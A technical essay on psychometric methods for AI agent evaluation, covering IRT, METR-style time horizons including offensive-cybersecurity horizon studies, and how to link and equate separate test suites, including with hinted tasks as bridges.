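This is the IRT formula with ln h in place of ability and ln t in place of difficulty. IRT estimates a task's difficulty from the agents' results, while METR uses human completion time, which it measures separately, as a proxy. A task that no agent has solved therefore still has a finite difficulty, and the scale is in familiar units of time. The steepness β is specific to each agent here, but to each task in the two-parameter IRT model.

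Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of 5 implies a β of about 0.86, so each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have a 77% chance of succeeding on a typical half-hour task and a 23% chance on a typical eight-hour one.

When difficulty is estimated from human time, any error in the time becomes an error in difficulty. Researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks. On the two suites of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the times come from those successes. A task that most people fail but a few solve quickly would therefore look easier than it is.

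Human time also leaves out some of what makes a task hard for agents. At a given length, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment. Difficulty varied widely among tasks with the same human time, and a suite with many tasks that are easy for their length raises every agent's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues trust the trend (a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025) more than any one agent's horizon.

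### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on a later version of METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their fuller model, a task's difficulty is

b = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

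where f is a flexible curve that can only rise, and a family is a group of similar tasks. This is an explanatory IRT model of the kind that grew out of Fischer's work, with human time as the explanation.

They found that f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and roughly linear elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

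The curved versions predicted held-out task families better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems in the data, the curved and straight versions nearly coincide, so the correction hardly changes their estimates. The correction is more useful as a warning that the line may not stay straight beyond about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks.

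METR's researchers had tried curves in earlier work, but they fitted a separate one to each AI system, and these predicted no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian used one curve for all systems, which takes far less data to estimate. After rescaling, the abilities in their model match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

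The analysis also shows that repeated runs can add little new information. When one system attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The fuller model therefore gives less weight to additional runs of the same system on the same task.

For a task that nobody solved, the model combines the difficulty expected from the task's human time with the record of failures. As an invented example, suppose tasks of a certain length are on average 1 logit harder than an agent's ability, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the agent fails one of them ten times. If the runs are independent, the best estimate of the task's difficulty rises from 1 to about 2.8 logits above the agent's ability, with a standard deviation of about 1. This estimate is finite, but it depends heavily on how well human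 time predicts difficulty. If the task were so long that the agent was almost certain to fail, ten failures would change the estimate much less.

### BRIDGE and the link between difficulty and time

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) worked in the opposite direction, estimating difficulty from agents' results first and then checking how it related to human time. The data combined METR's tasks with SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), GDPval (professional office work) and Cybench, and included results for about half of the possible pairs of AI model and task. *BRIDGE* fitted the two-parameter model to all of these results at once, then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks.

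The line fits well, with an R² of 0.81. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. The researchers then used the line to predict human times for the other benchmarks. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time, although the R² was only 0.45.

The difference between those two R² values is unsurprising, because METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours and almost any sensible measure of difficulty can distinguish a one-second task from a day's work. Predicting which of two capture-the-flag challenges is harder is much more difficult. When Krsteski and Meyer repeated the calibration on the tasks in their own collection that had human times, the rank correlation on held-out tasks was only 0.42, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Their mix of tasks probably explains part of the gap.

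BRIDGE can't reliably estimate the difficulty of tasks that no model has solved, so Liu, Gala and colleagues left those tasks out of their Cybench data. An analyst could predict difficulty from human time, but should fit a new line rather than invert the published one. The inverted line implies that a tenfold increase in human time adds 2.8 units of difficulty. A regression fitted in that direction would give about 2.3 (calculated from the published slope and R²), because it allows for the scatter around the line. The gap between the two predictions is larger for tasks much longer than the ones agents have solved.

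The study also estimates that the horizon of the best models doubles about every six months. It presents this as independent confirmation of METR's trend, but the confirmation is only partly independent because METR's tasks supply the calibration and a good share of the results.

### Predicting difficulty from the description

Timing people takes a lot of labor: the human attempts in METR's study took 2,529 hours in total. Asking a language model to estimate how long a task would take an expert requires less. When Liu, Gala and colleagues tried this on Cybench with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

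Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict difficulty without running any agents on the task. They had a language model read each task's description and write out its reasoning about the task, then measured how unpredictable five smaller models found that text, word by word. They combined these measures with the structure of the description, numerical summaries of its meaning, and information about the benchmark. They estimate that this uses about 25 times fewer tokens than running agents ten times on each task.

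The predictions were better than chance but not very accurate. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.399 on new tasks from benchmarks in the training data and 0.225 on tasks from benchmarks outside it. The length of the description alone gave a correlation of about 0.1 in both cases. In a related test, the method picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time when it had trained on that benchmark and 60% when it hadn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

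Other ways of scoring such predictions can make them look much better. *Agent Psychometrics*, an earlier study of coding tasks, paired successful attempts with failed ones and measured how often the successful attempt had the higher predicted chance of success. Assigning every task its benchmark's average difficulty gets 80.6% of those pairs right, even though it can't tell tasks in the same benchmark apart.

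Even an accurate version of this method would only partly solve the problem of unsolved tasks, because Krsteski and Meyer predict difficulty relative to other tasks in the same benchmark, not on a scale shared across benchmarks. They recommend the method for ranking new candidate tasks in a suite that agents have already attempted.

The method can also help find broken tasks. A task that nobody solves may be impossible rather than difficult, so it makes sense to check that a person can solve it before assigning it a high difficulty. One software task that auditors had flagged for missing information looked average in difficulty from its description, but only 9% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI's audit found material problems in 59.4% of 138 frequently failed tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

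### Time horizons for cyber tasks

Three groups of results come from applying METR's method to offensive cybersecurity. *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five benchmarks, with tasks that take humans from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months. Peters calls the study rough because each model attempted each task once and most of the human times were AI-assisted estimates.

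That work led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia. On the grant page *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Peters describes the group's larger study as grounded in work with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study covers 291 tasks. The best agents, built on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours with a two-million-token budget. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024.

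AISI measures a stricter horizon, at 80% success, on its own suite of short cyber tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the horizon's doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model keeps the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends.

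| Study | Where the human times come from | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Mostly AI-assisted estimates, with competition times for Cybench | 50% | About 5 months, for models from 2019 to mid-2025 |
| Lyptus Research | A study with ten security professionals | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024, as estimated in February 2026 |

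The recent doubling times are fairly close to each other and to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results for the same period. But the long-run trends in the two studies that go back to 2019 differ by almost a factor of two. The studies used different tasks and different human times, and either could explain the gap.

If every human time estimate is a third of the true value, every horizon is too, so the doubling time doesn't change. It does change if the error varies with task length. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. They suggest that the SWE-bench annotators underestimated the easy tasks in particular, which would widen the range of task times and make progress look faster.

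Lyptus also gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, which raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, indicates that Lyptus reran only the failed tasks. If so, part of the increase comes from the second attempt rather than the larger budget, just as a useless hint seems to help when evaluators rerun only failed tasks. If attempts were independent and the steepness matched that calculated above for METR's tasks, a second attempt at the same budget would multiply the horizon by about 2.8, to nearly 9 hours. The real effect is probably much smaller, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. A clean comparison would run all 291 tasks at both budgets.

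AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep its measurements comparable over time. The limit is also meant to make the strongest agents fail sometimes, because without it their success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. In a separate piece on token budgets, AISI says more generally that a measured horizon depends on the budget allowed.

Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. These results set no clear upper limit on its ability, just as a task that nobody solves has no upper limit on its difficulty. Human times can't fix this, since the suite's longest task takes 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

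AISI's cyber ranges contain longer tasks, but AISI left them out of its time horizon estimates because it had only two ranges at the time. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for a 32-step simulated corporate network. This appears to be AISI's range "The Last Ones", which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. That result doesn't establish that the agent's 50% horizon is over 20 hours, because it comes from a single task with a much larger token budget, and the task may be unusually easy or hard for agents compared with other 20-hour tasks.

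### How good are the human times?

Cybench records human time as first-solve time, which is how long the first team took to solve the task in the original competition. This is the fastest result among all the teams that entered, whereas METR averages the times of several professionals. If the fastest team is five times as fast as a typical expert, an analyst who uses its time will underestimate every horizon by a factor of five.

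Peters thinks this may be a significant reason the 6-minute horizon was only about a tenth of METR's figure for software. Peters also used the Cybench first-solve times as reference points when estimating times for two other benchmarks.

First-solve times can also be too long. A competition clock usually keeps running while a team works on other challenges, so the recorded time may include hours when nobody was working on the task. But several teammates may have worked on it at once, making the total labour greater than the recorded time. These errors differ from task to task, so multiplying all the times by one factor would not remove them.

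The summary of the Lyptus study hints at how large the discrepancies might be. It lists human times for Cybench tasks from 37 minutes to 6.3 hours, while the competition times run from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The longest time is about 10 times the shortest in the Lyptus figures, compared with about 750 times in the competition figures. Lyptus may have used only some of the 40 tasks. Experts who estimate times may also avoid extreme values, which would make very short tasks look longer and very long ones look shorter. Peters had planned to reconcile professional estimates with first-solve times where both were available, and comparing the two task by task would help settle which explanation is right.

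Many of the human times in all these scales are estimates. Experts estimated the time for 29% of the tasks in the METR data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, and for nearly two thirds of the tasks in AISI's suite. AISI also has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. Human times are therefore least certain for the longest tasks, which agents are also least likely to solve.

When estimating a task's difficulty from human time, who the humans are matters at least as much as whether anyone timed them. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's own software problems to outside contractors and to the people who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

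### Human time for a hinted task

METR's human times are for people who know the field but have no specific knowledge of the task. A hint supplies some of that specific knowledge, so the hinted version should have its own, shorter human time. The obvious way to find it is to time people who have the hint. An analyst could then predict the hint effect for agents from the human times alone:

δ ≈ β × ln(time without the hint / time with the hint)

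At the steepness from METR's tasks, a hint that cuts a four-hour task to one hour should add about 1.2 logits. The 1.6 logits that guidance added for the agents in ProtoArena would correspond to cutting the time a person needs to about a sixth. Both figures are rough illustrations, since the steepness comes from software tasks and might well differ for network attacks.

The formula assumes that a hint reduces difficulty by equivalent amounts for people and agents, which could easily be false. In AgentCyberRange, agents often failed to reach the vulnerable pages at all, so giving them the addresses helped a lot. A person might find the same pages in a few minutes, so the hint would barely change the human time. A hint about how a well-known protocol works could do the opposite, saving a person an hour of reading while giving the agent no new information.

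None of these time-horizon studies appears to have timed comparable people on the same tasks with and without a fixed hint. The comparison of contractors with maintainers comes closest, because only the maintainers knew the code. By the formula, a 5- to 18-fold difference in time corresponds to 1.4 to 2.5 logits. But maintainers also have practice with that kind of problem, and no short hint could give a contractor everything a maintainer knows.

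RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people attempted cyber challenges with help from chatbots. The harder challenges were very difficult for both novices and more technical users. We can learn little from this about how much a hint helps, because a chatbot's help depends on what the person asks, much like an expert's help during an agent's run.

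Some published human times may already assume a hint. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The Lyptus study includes CyberGym, which gives agents a description at level 1 but not at level 0. If the professionals' times assume that description, using them for level 0 would underestimate how hard the unaided task is. Reports of human times should therefore state what information the person had at the start, as reports of agents' scores should.

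Measuring a hint's effect on people properly would take two randomly assigned groups, since people can't be reset between attempts as agents can. Evaluators would need to count failures as well as times, because a hint may let more people finish a task without making the successful ones any faster. Comparing only successful times would miss that benefit.

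## Linking separate test suites to one scale

The time a person needs to complete a task gives tasks from different suites a common unit, but two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. An analyst can also link two suites directly, through agents or tasks that appear in both. Educational testers have worked on linking tests for about a century, and one of their main lessons is that scores can be interchangeable only if the tests are very similar.

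### Equating and weaker links

Linking is any method that relates scores from two tests to each other, and equating is its strictest form. After equating, a score from either test can replace a score from the other for any purpose. The standard list of requirements comes from Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*:

- **Same construct:** both tests measure the same ability.
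- **Equal reliability:** both tests measure it equally precisely.
- **Symmetry:** converting a score from A to B and back again returns the original score.
- **Equity:** a test-taker has no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- **Population invariance:** the link comes out the same whichever subgroup of test-takers supplies the data.

In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) adds that test-takers must work under the same conditions, including the same instructions, time limits and aids. For agents, this would mean the same scaffold, token budget and internet access. Moses also describes the requirements as aspirations that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly.

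Ordinary regression can't link test suites A and B because the link must be symmetric, and the line that best predicts scores on B from scores on A differs from the line that best predicts A from B. For the same reason, an analyst can't simply invert BRIDGE's line between difficulty and human time.

Specialists disagree about whether tests must be equally reliable to be equated. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* notes that Frederic Lord, who first applied IRT to equating, left equal reliability off his 1980 list of requirements, and the paper calls it more of a convenience than a requirement. But Holland, in *A Framework and History for Score Linking*, reports that Lord thought tests need equal reliability because of equity, the principle that it should not matter to test takers which test they take. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if an agent scores above a threshold,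 and the agent's true ability is slightly above it. A noisy suite is more likely than a precise one to give a score below the threshold, so the developer would prefer the noisy suite even if both are right on average.

Population invariance is easier to check. Dorans and Holland use a root-mean-square difference to measure how far the links for different subgroups depart from the overall link. Suppose the estimated shift between two suites is 1.2 logits using one developer's agents, 1.8 using everyone else's, and 1.5 in the overall link. With equal weights, the root-mean-square difference is 0.3 logits. If this difference is much larger than chance would produce, the link depends on whose agents the analyst used.

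When tests fail some of these requirements, weaker links may still be useful. *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (Linn, 1993) distinguishes five types of linking, and a National Academies report discusses four: equating, calibration, projection and moderation. The table adds concordance, which Holland describes, and gives a possible use for each type in agent testing.

| Type of link | Relation between the tests | What the link allows | Possible use |
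|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Same construct, reliability and conditions | Using the scores interchangeably | A suite and its replacement, built to the same specification |
| Calibration | Same construct, but different reliability or difficulty | Placing results on one scale, with different precision | A full suite and a short version of it |
| Concordance | Similar constructs, different specifications | Finding corresponding scores for a stated group of agents | Two cyber suites from different organisations |
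| Projection | Any two related tests | Predicting one score from the other, in one direction | Predicting cyber range results from capture-the-flag results |
| Moderation | Different constructs | Comparing an agent's standing on each test relative to other agents | A cyber suite and a self-replication suite |

Kolen and Brennan point out in their textbook on equating that "calibration" has several meanings. The table follows Linn's usage, in which the tests may differ in difficulty or reliability. Holland reserves the word for tests of similar difficulty that differ in reliability. In IRT, it usually means estimating the difficulties and discriminations of tasks.

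The bottom row of the table is the easiest to misread. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, reports mathematical and verbal scores on aligned scales so students can see which part they did better on relative to a reference group. Holland stresses that this alignment does not provide a way to convert a mathematical score into a verbal one. Similarly, an analyst could scale cyber and self-replication scores to have the same average and spread, but equal scores would not represent equal amounts of one ability.

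Two cyber suites from different organisations rarely meet the conditions for equating. Their tasks draw on different skills, one may have 40 tasks and the other 1,500, and their evaluators set different budgets. A realistic goal is a calibration or a concordance, with a statement of which agents it applies to. Mislevy (1992) similarly warns in *Linking Educational Assessments* against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable.

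### Shared tasks, shared agents, or both

If one group of agents does better on suite A than another group does on suite B, either A is easier or the first group is stronger. Separating these explanations requires the suites to have something in common.

One way to link two suites is to include some of the same tasks in both. Different agents can then take each suite, and their results on the shared tasks show how the two groups compare. Educational testers often use this design because each person needs to take only one test. The National Academies report says that the shared tasks, or anchors, must cover the same content as the tests they link. A few web challenges would therefore make a poor anchor between suites of mostly memory-corruption tasks.

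The other option is to have the same agents take both suites. Moses notes that this design works with relatively small samples and lets an analyst calculate the correlation between the tests, which is a direct check on whether they measure the same thing. When people take both tests, tiredness or practice from one can affect their performance on the other, but this doesn't happen with an agent that starts every run afresh.

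Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used shared test-takers to link scales that had been fitted separately. They wanted to fit an IRT model to several large question sets, but fitting each set all at once would have taken too much computation. For one set, 5,600 questions from the everyday-reasoning benchmark HellaSwag, they fitted 50 subsets separately and joined the 50 scales using 3,467 language models that had answered every question. This would be almost impossible with people, who, as the paper points out, can rarely answer every question in such a large collection.

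Linking the 50 subsets was unusually easy because they all came from the same benchmark. Cyber suites differ from one another much more and have only a few agents in common. Running an agent through a cyber range also costs far more than asking a model a multiple-choice question.

The agents must also be the same. If one evaluator runs a language model in its developer's scaffold and another runs it in a simple command loop, the suites share a model but not an agent. Developers also withdraw old models, which then can't be used to link current suites to future ones. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep their files. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) includes a regularly retested panel of open-weight models among the designs needed for long-term comparisons. Yet none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's collection of public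 results has a METR time horizon.

Evaluators can also share both tasks and agents between suites, which takes more work but lets them check the link. Suppose they estimate a shift of 1.3 logits between two suites from the shared tasks and 1.9 from the shared agents. If that difference is larger than chance would explain, either the tasks or the agents have changed.

### Finding the shift and the unit

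When an analyst fits two suites separately, each fit sets its own zero and its own unit. Converting suite B's scale to suite A's requires two numbers, a multiplier S for the unit and a shift K for the zero:

θ on A = S × (θ on B) + K

The same formula converts task difficulties, and discriminations are divided by S so that the predicted success rates stay the same.

In the following invented example, three agents have taken both suites.

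| Agent | Ability on A's scale | Ability on B's scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The simplest method assumes that the units are equal and uses the average difference as the shift K. The agents average 1.0 on A and −0.33 on B, so K is 1.33, and a task with difficulty 0.9 on B's scale has a difficulty of about 2.23 on A's.

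The mean/sigma method also estimates the unit. It sets S to the standard deviation of the scores on A divided by the standard deviation on B, then chooses K so that the averages match. Here both standard deviations are about 0.80, so S is almost exactly 1 and the method still places the task at 2.23.

Now suppose that Agent 3 refused some of suite B's tasks and the evaluators counted the refusals as failures, which lowered its estimated ability on B from 0.5 to −0.3. The table shows where each method would place the same task on A's scale.

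| Method | No refusals | Agent 3 refuses some B tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 2.23 | 2.50 |
| Mean/sigma | 2.23 | 3.75 |
| Median difference | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| Average difference, leaving out Agent 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Mean/sigma does worst because the refusals also bring the three scores on B closer together. This method assigns B a larger unit when its scores are less spread out, so one unit on B becomes about 1.8 units on A, which stretches B's whole scale.

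The problem is easy to spot here because Agent 3's difference would be 2.1, while the other two are 1.3 and 1.4. If all three agents had refused a similar share of B's tasks, their differences would still agree, and the link would make B's tasks look too hard with no sign of the error.

Real ability estimates would also be noisier than these. If their errors were independent, with a standard error of 0.3 logits each, the average shift from three agents would have a standard error of about 0.24 logits, even if no agent refused and the units were equal.

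Published cyber results give an idea of how much the shift can vary between agents. Four language models have results on both AgentCyberRange's web track and ExploitBench. The last column below shows the difference in log-odds between triggering a known flaw in ExploitBench and exploiting a web vulnerability without hints. It is a rough calculation from the published success rates.

| Model | Web vulnerabilities exploited without hints | ExploitBench flaws triggered | Difference in logits |
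|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 27 of 41 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 24 of 41 | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 13 of 41 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0% | 16 of 41 | 3.0 |

The average difference is 2.3 logits, and leaving out any one model gives an average between 2.0 and 2.5. But the differences for GLM and Kimi are 1.4 logits apart, a factor of four in the odds. Some of that gap is probably due to chance. The two teams also chose their scaffolds and budgets separately, and ExploitBench counts a flaw if any of three runs triggered it. Browsing web applications and crashing a JavaScript engine may also require different skills.

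The unit is harder to estimate than the shift. Costa examined seven AI systems that METR had measured with two versions of its time-horizon method. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a plot of new against old horizons on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. The fitted slope was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a horizon that doubles under the old version grows 2.3-fold under the new one. Joining the two series with a simple shift would therefore give the wrong recent growth rate.

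With seven systems, Costa's test had an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with similar noise and a similar spread of scores, or fewer if evaluators chose systems from across the range. For cyber suites with results for only five or six agents, it may be safer to assume equal units and report how the results change if that assumption is off by 25%.

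### Matching curves and fitting everything together

When two suites share tasks rather than agents, an analyst can apply the mean/sigma method to the difficulties of those tasks. Its weakness is that it gives every difficulty the same weight, even those the data barely determine. Suppose one of five shared tasks is so hard that its estimated difficulty is 5 logits in one fit and, after conversion to the same scale, 7 in the other. For an agent with ability 1, this difference lowers the chance of success only from 1.8% to 0.2%, but it moves the average difficulty of the five tasks by 0.4 logits.

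Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord proposed a method that avoids this by matching predicted success instead. Adding up the chances of success on all the shared tasks gives the number that an agent of ability θ should solve:

T(θ) = P₁(θ) + P₂(θ) + … + Pₙ(θ)

Each suite's fit produces its own version of this curve. The Stocking–Lord method chooses the values of S and K for suite B's fit that minimise the squared gap between the two curves, summed over a range of abilities. The task in the example would then matter very little, because most agents would almost certainly fail it at either difficulty. The range of abilities should cover the agents of interest, since a good match among weak agents doesn't guarantee one among strong agents.

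Cook and Eignor's *IRT Equating Methods* explains that an analyst needs these conversions when tasks have been fitted in separate runs. The alternative is a joint fit, in which the analyst fits a single model to every success and failure from both suites and leaves out the combinations of agent and task that nobody tried. Shared agents or tasks then put everything on one scale without a separate conversion. BRIDGE used this approach for its five benchmarks. Unlike a simple average of three differences, a joint fit also gives less weight to agents with few runs.

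IRT software can place test suites on one scale even when they share no agents or tasks. Many programs assume in advance that abilities and difficulties are spread around zero, and the suites are then linked only by that assumption. If suite A's agents are all much stronger than suite B's, the result will be badly wrong but will look normal. Before trusting a joint fit, an analyst should check that a chain of shared agents or tasks connects all the suites, and that the shared agents have some successes and some failures in both suites at each link.

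A misfit in one suite can also distort the entire joint scale. For example, if one suite's outcomes are erratic and the analyst gives all tasks the same discrimination, the erratic results will affect the ability estimates used for every other suite. Comparing the joint fit with separate fits can help find such problems.

### Fixed anchors across model generations

Benchmarks wear out as AI improves, so a long-running scale has to pass from old tasks to new ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, faced this problem when trying to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability was falling. The study needed one capability scale for 782 models that had taken different selections from 64 benchmarks, with 4,605 scores in total. Its formula resembles the two-parameter IRT model but predicts the score s on a whole benchmark instead of success on one task:

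ln(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d) + error

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty. Zhu set the rule for choosing anchors before the analysis. A benchmark qualified if it had at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and at least ten from models released after, and if the later models' scores still had a standard deviation of at least 0.10 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Ten benchmarks passed, including METR's time horizons. Cybench did not, because it had scores for only 22 models and too few of them were released before July 2024.

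Zhu first fitted the model to the ten anchors alone, then held their difficulties and discriminations fixed while estimating everything else. This prevents a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale that connects old and new models. But any flaw in an anchor affects the rest of the scale, so Zhu tested the anchors for differential item functioning. The test adds a term to each benchmark's difficulty for models from a later period. If that term is clearly different from zero, the benchmark has become easier or harder for later models than their overall capability would predict.

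The planned test compared models released before and after each benchmark's publication. It could not be run for seven of the ten anchors, because nearly every model in the data was newer than the benchmark. It flagged the other three, according to the study's appendix. A second test compared models by year of release and flagged six of the nine anchors with enough data. One of the six was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Zhu had used to define the scale's zero and unit. MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, was the only anchor that neither test flagged.

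Zhu considers the flags consistent with contamination, in which later models saw the questions or answers during training. The test can't prove this, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

Refitting the scale without the six flagged anchors hardly changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated fall in prices. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the estimated fall shrank from 59% a year to 32%. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for error in the capability estimates, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a change that could be due to chance. The estimated fall depends on how far apart the models are on the scale, and the flagged anchors had affected those distances much more than the order.

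This matters for hinted tests because a hint's effect, like one agent's lead over another, is measured as a distance on the scale. Zhu's scale had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, another scale that combines many benchmarks, but a rank correlation compares only order, so it doesn't show whether the distances are right.

### How anchors decay

If solutions to anchor tasks, the tasks shared by both suites, leak, progress looks faster than it is. Suppose an old and a new suite share ten anchors, and solutions to three of them have since appeared online. If newer agents find those three 2 logits easier because of this, the ten anchors look 0.6 logits easier on average. The link then places everything in the new suite 0.6 logits too high, overestimating both the new agents' ability and the new tasks' difficulty. Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping anchors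 private. They can also drop any anchor whose difficulty has changed much more or less than the others'.

An anchor becomes uninformative when it is saturated, meaning that the best agents score close to the maximum. Zhu counted a benchmark as saturated once at least half of the most capable models had scored within 5 percentage points of its maximum. Three of the 64 benchmarks reached that point, in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and all three were anchors. This is partly because an anchor has to be old enough to have scores from early models, and the benchmarks that new models have nearly solved are old ones. CyberGym's level 1 is similarly saturated and can now link only weaker agents.

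Changes in the scaffold can alter an anchor task's difficulty even when its text stays the same. A task that once required the agent to write its own network scanner is easier if the new scaffold includes one. If evaluators give the new scaffold only to new agents, the scanner's benefit will appear in the linked scores as a gain in ability on old tasks. Evaluators can separate the scaffold's effect from differences in ability by also running a few old agents in the new scaffold.

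Difficulty estimates also become less accurate without any such visible cause. Li, Tang and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions in ARC, a science benchmark, from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then used those estimates to measure the ability of 322 later models. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they divided models at random. When they instead held out a family of models with a different architecture, the error was only 0.091. The difficulty estimates therefore transferred well to an unfamiliar architecture, but less well to newer models.

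### Hinted tasks as a bridge

Running the same agents on an easy suite and a much harder one can't link the two if each agent gets useful results on only one of them. Older agents may solve half of the easy suite and none of the hard one, while the newest agents solve all of the easy suite and part of the hard one. Perfect scores and zeros give no finite ability estimates, so no agent has estimates from both suites that could be used to align their scales.

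Hints can fill the gap by providing versions of the hard tasks that both groups sometimes solve. The following invented example has four steps:

1. The easy suite, A, gives the older agents an ability of 0.
2. With a hint, the older agents solve a typical task from the hard suite, B, 40% of the time. The hinted task therefore has a difficulty of 0.4 on A's scale.
3. The newest agents solve the same hinted task 80% of the time, which gives them an ability of 1.8.
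4. Without the hint, the newest agents solve the task 20% of the time. Its unaided difficulty is therefore 3.2.

The hint effect is therefore about 2.8 logits. This effect can be estimated from the newest agents because they have mixed results both with and without the hint, but not from the older agents, which never solve the task unaided.

To save money, an evaluator might skip the runs without the hint and assume a hint effect taken from another suite. Using the 1.6 logits from ProtoArena would put the task's unaided difficulty at 2.0 instead of 3.2. An agent of ability 2 would then appear to have a 50% chance of solving the task unaided, when its real chance is 23%. Any error in the assumed hint effect causes an equal error in the estimate of unaided difficulty, which matters most for a dangerous capability test. The evaluator therefore has to measure the hint effect on the bridge tasks.

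The bridge also assumes that the hinted task's curve has the expected steepness. In the physics tutoring study, this steepness, called discrimination, fell by about half after students had used hints. If the same happened here, the success rates of 40% and 80% would put the newest agents at 3.6 instead of 1.8, and the unaided task at 5.0. Running several agents of intermediate ability on the hinted tasks would show how steep the curve is.

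A hint can also change which skill a task measures. For example, when AgentCyberRange gives the agent a list of vulnerable pages, the agent mainly has to exploit the vulnerabilities. The hinted tasks might link very well to an easy suite that tests exploitation, but the unaided tasks also require finding the vulnerable pages, which the easy suite doesn't measure.

Educational testers face much the same problem in vertical scaling, which puts school tests for different ages on one scale. Tests for neighbouring grades share some material, so testers can link each pair and chain the links together. Holland warns that linking a fourth-grade reading test to a fifth-grade one is likely to give somewhat different results depending on which grade supplies the data. Likewise, results from weak and strong agents may place the same hinted task at different points on the scale. Where the two groups'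 abilities overlap, evaluators should estimate the link separately from each group and compare the results.

Errors accumulate along such a chain. Three independent links with standard errors of 0.3 logits each give a total standard error of 0.52 logits. Biases in the same direction add up faster, so if every link is 0.2 logits too high, the end of the chain is 0.6 logits too high. Errors in the unit multiply, so three links that each stretch the scale by 10% together stretch it by 33%. More runs reduce the random error but not the biases.

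The chain should therefore be as short as the agents allow. In ProtoArena, for example, the agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 attempted all three levels of guidance. Its gain from the least guidance to the middle level has a standard error of about 0.41 logits, and its gain from the middle level to the most guidance has one of about 0.32. Treating these errors as independent would give the total gain a standard error of 0.52, but comparing the two end levels directly gives 0.41, because chance variation at the middle level raises one gain and lowers the other. A middle level is useful for linking when no single agent has both successes and failures at each end level.

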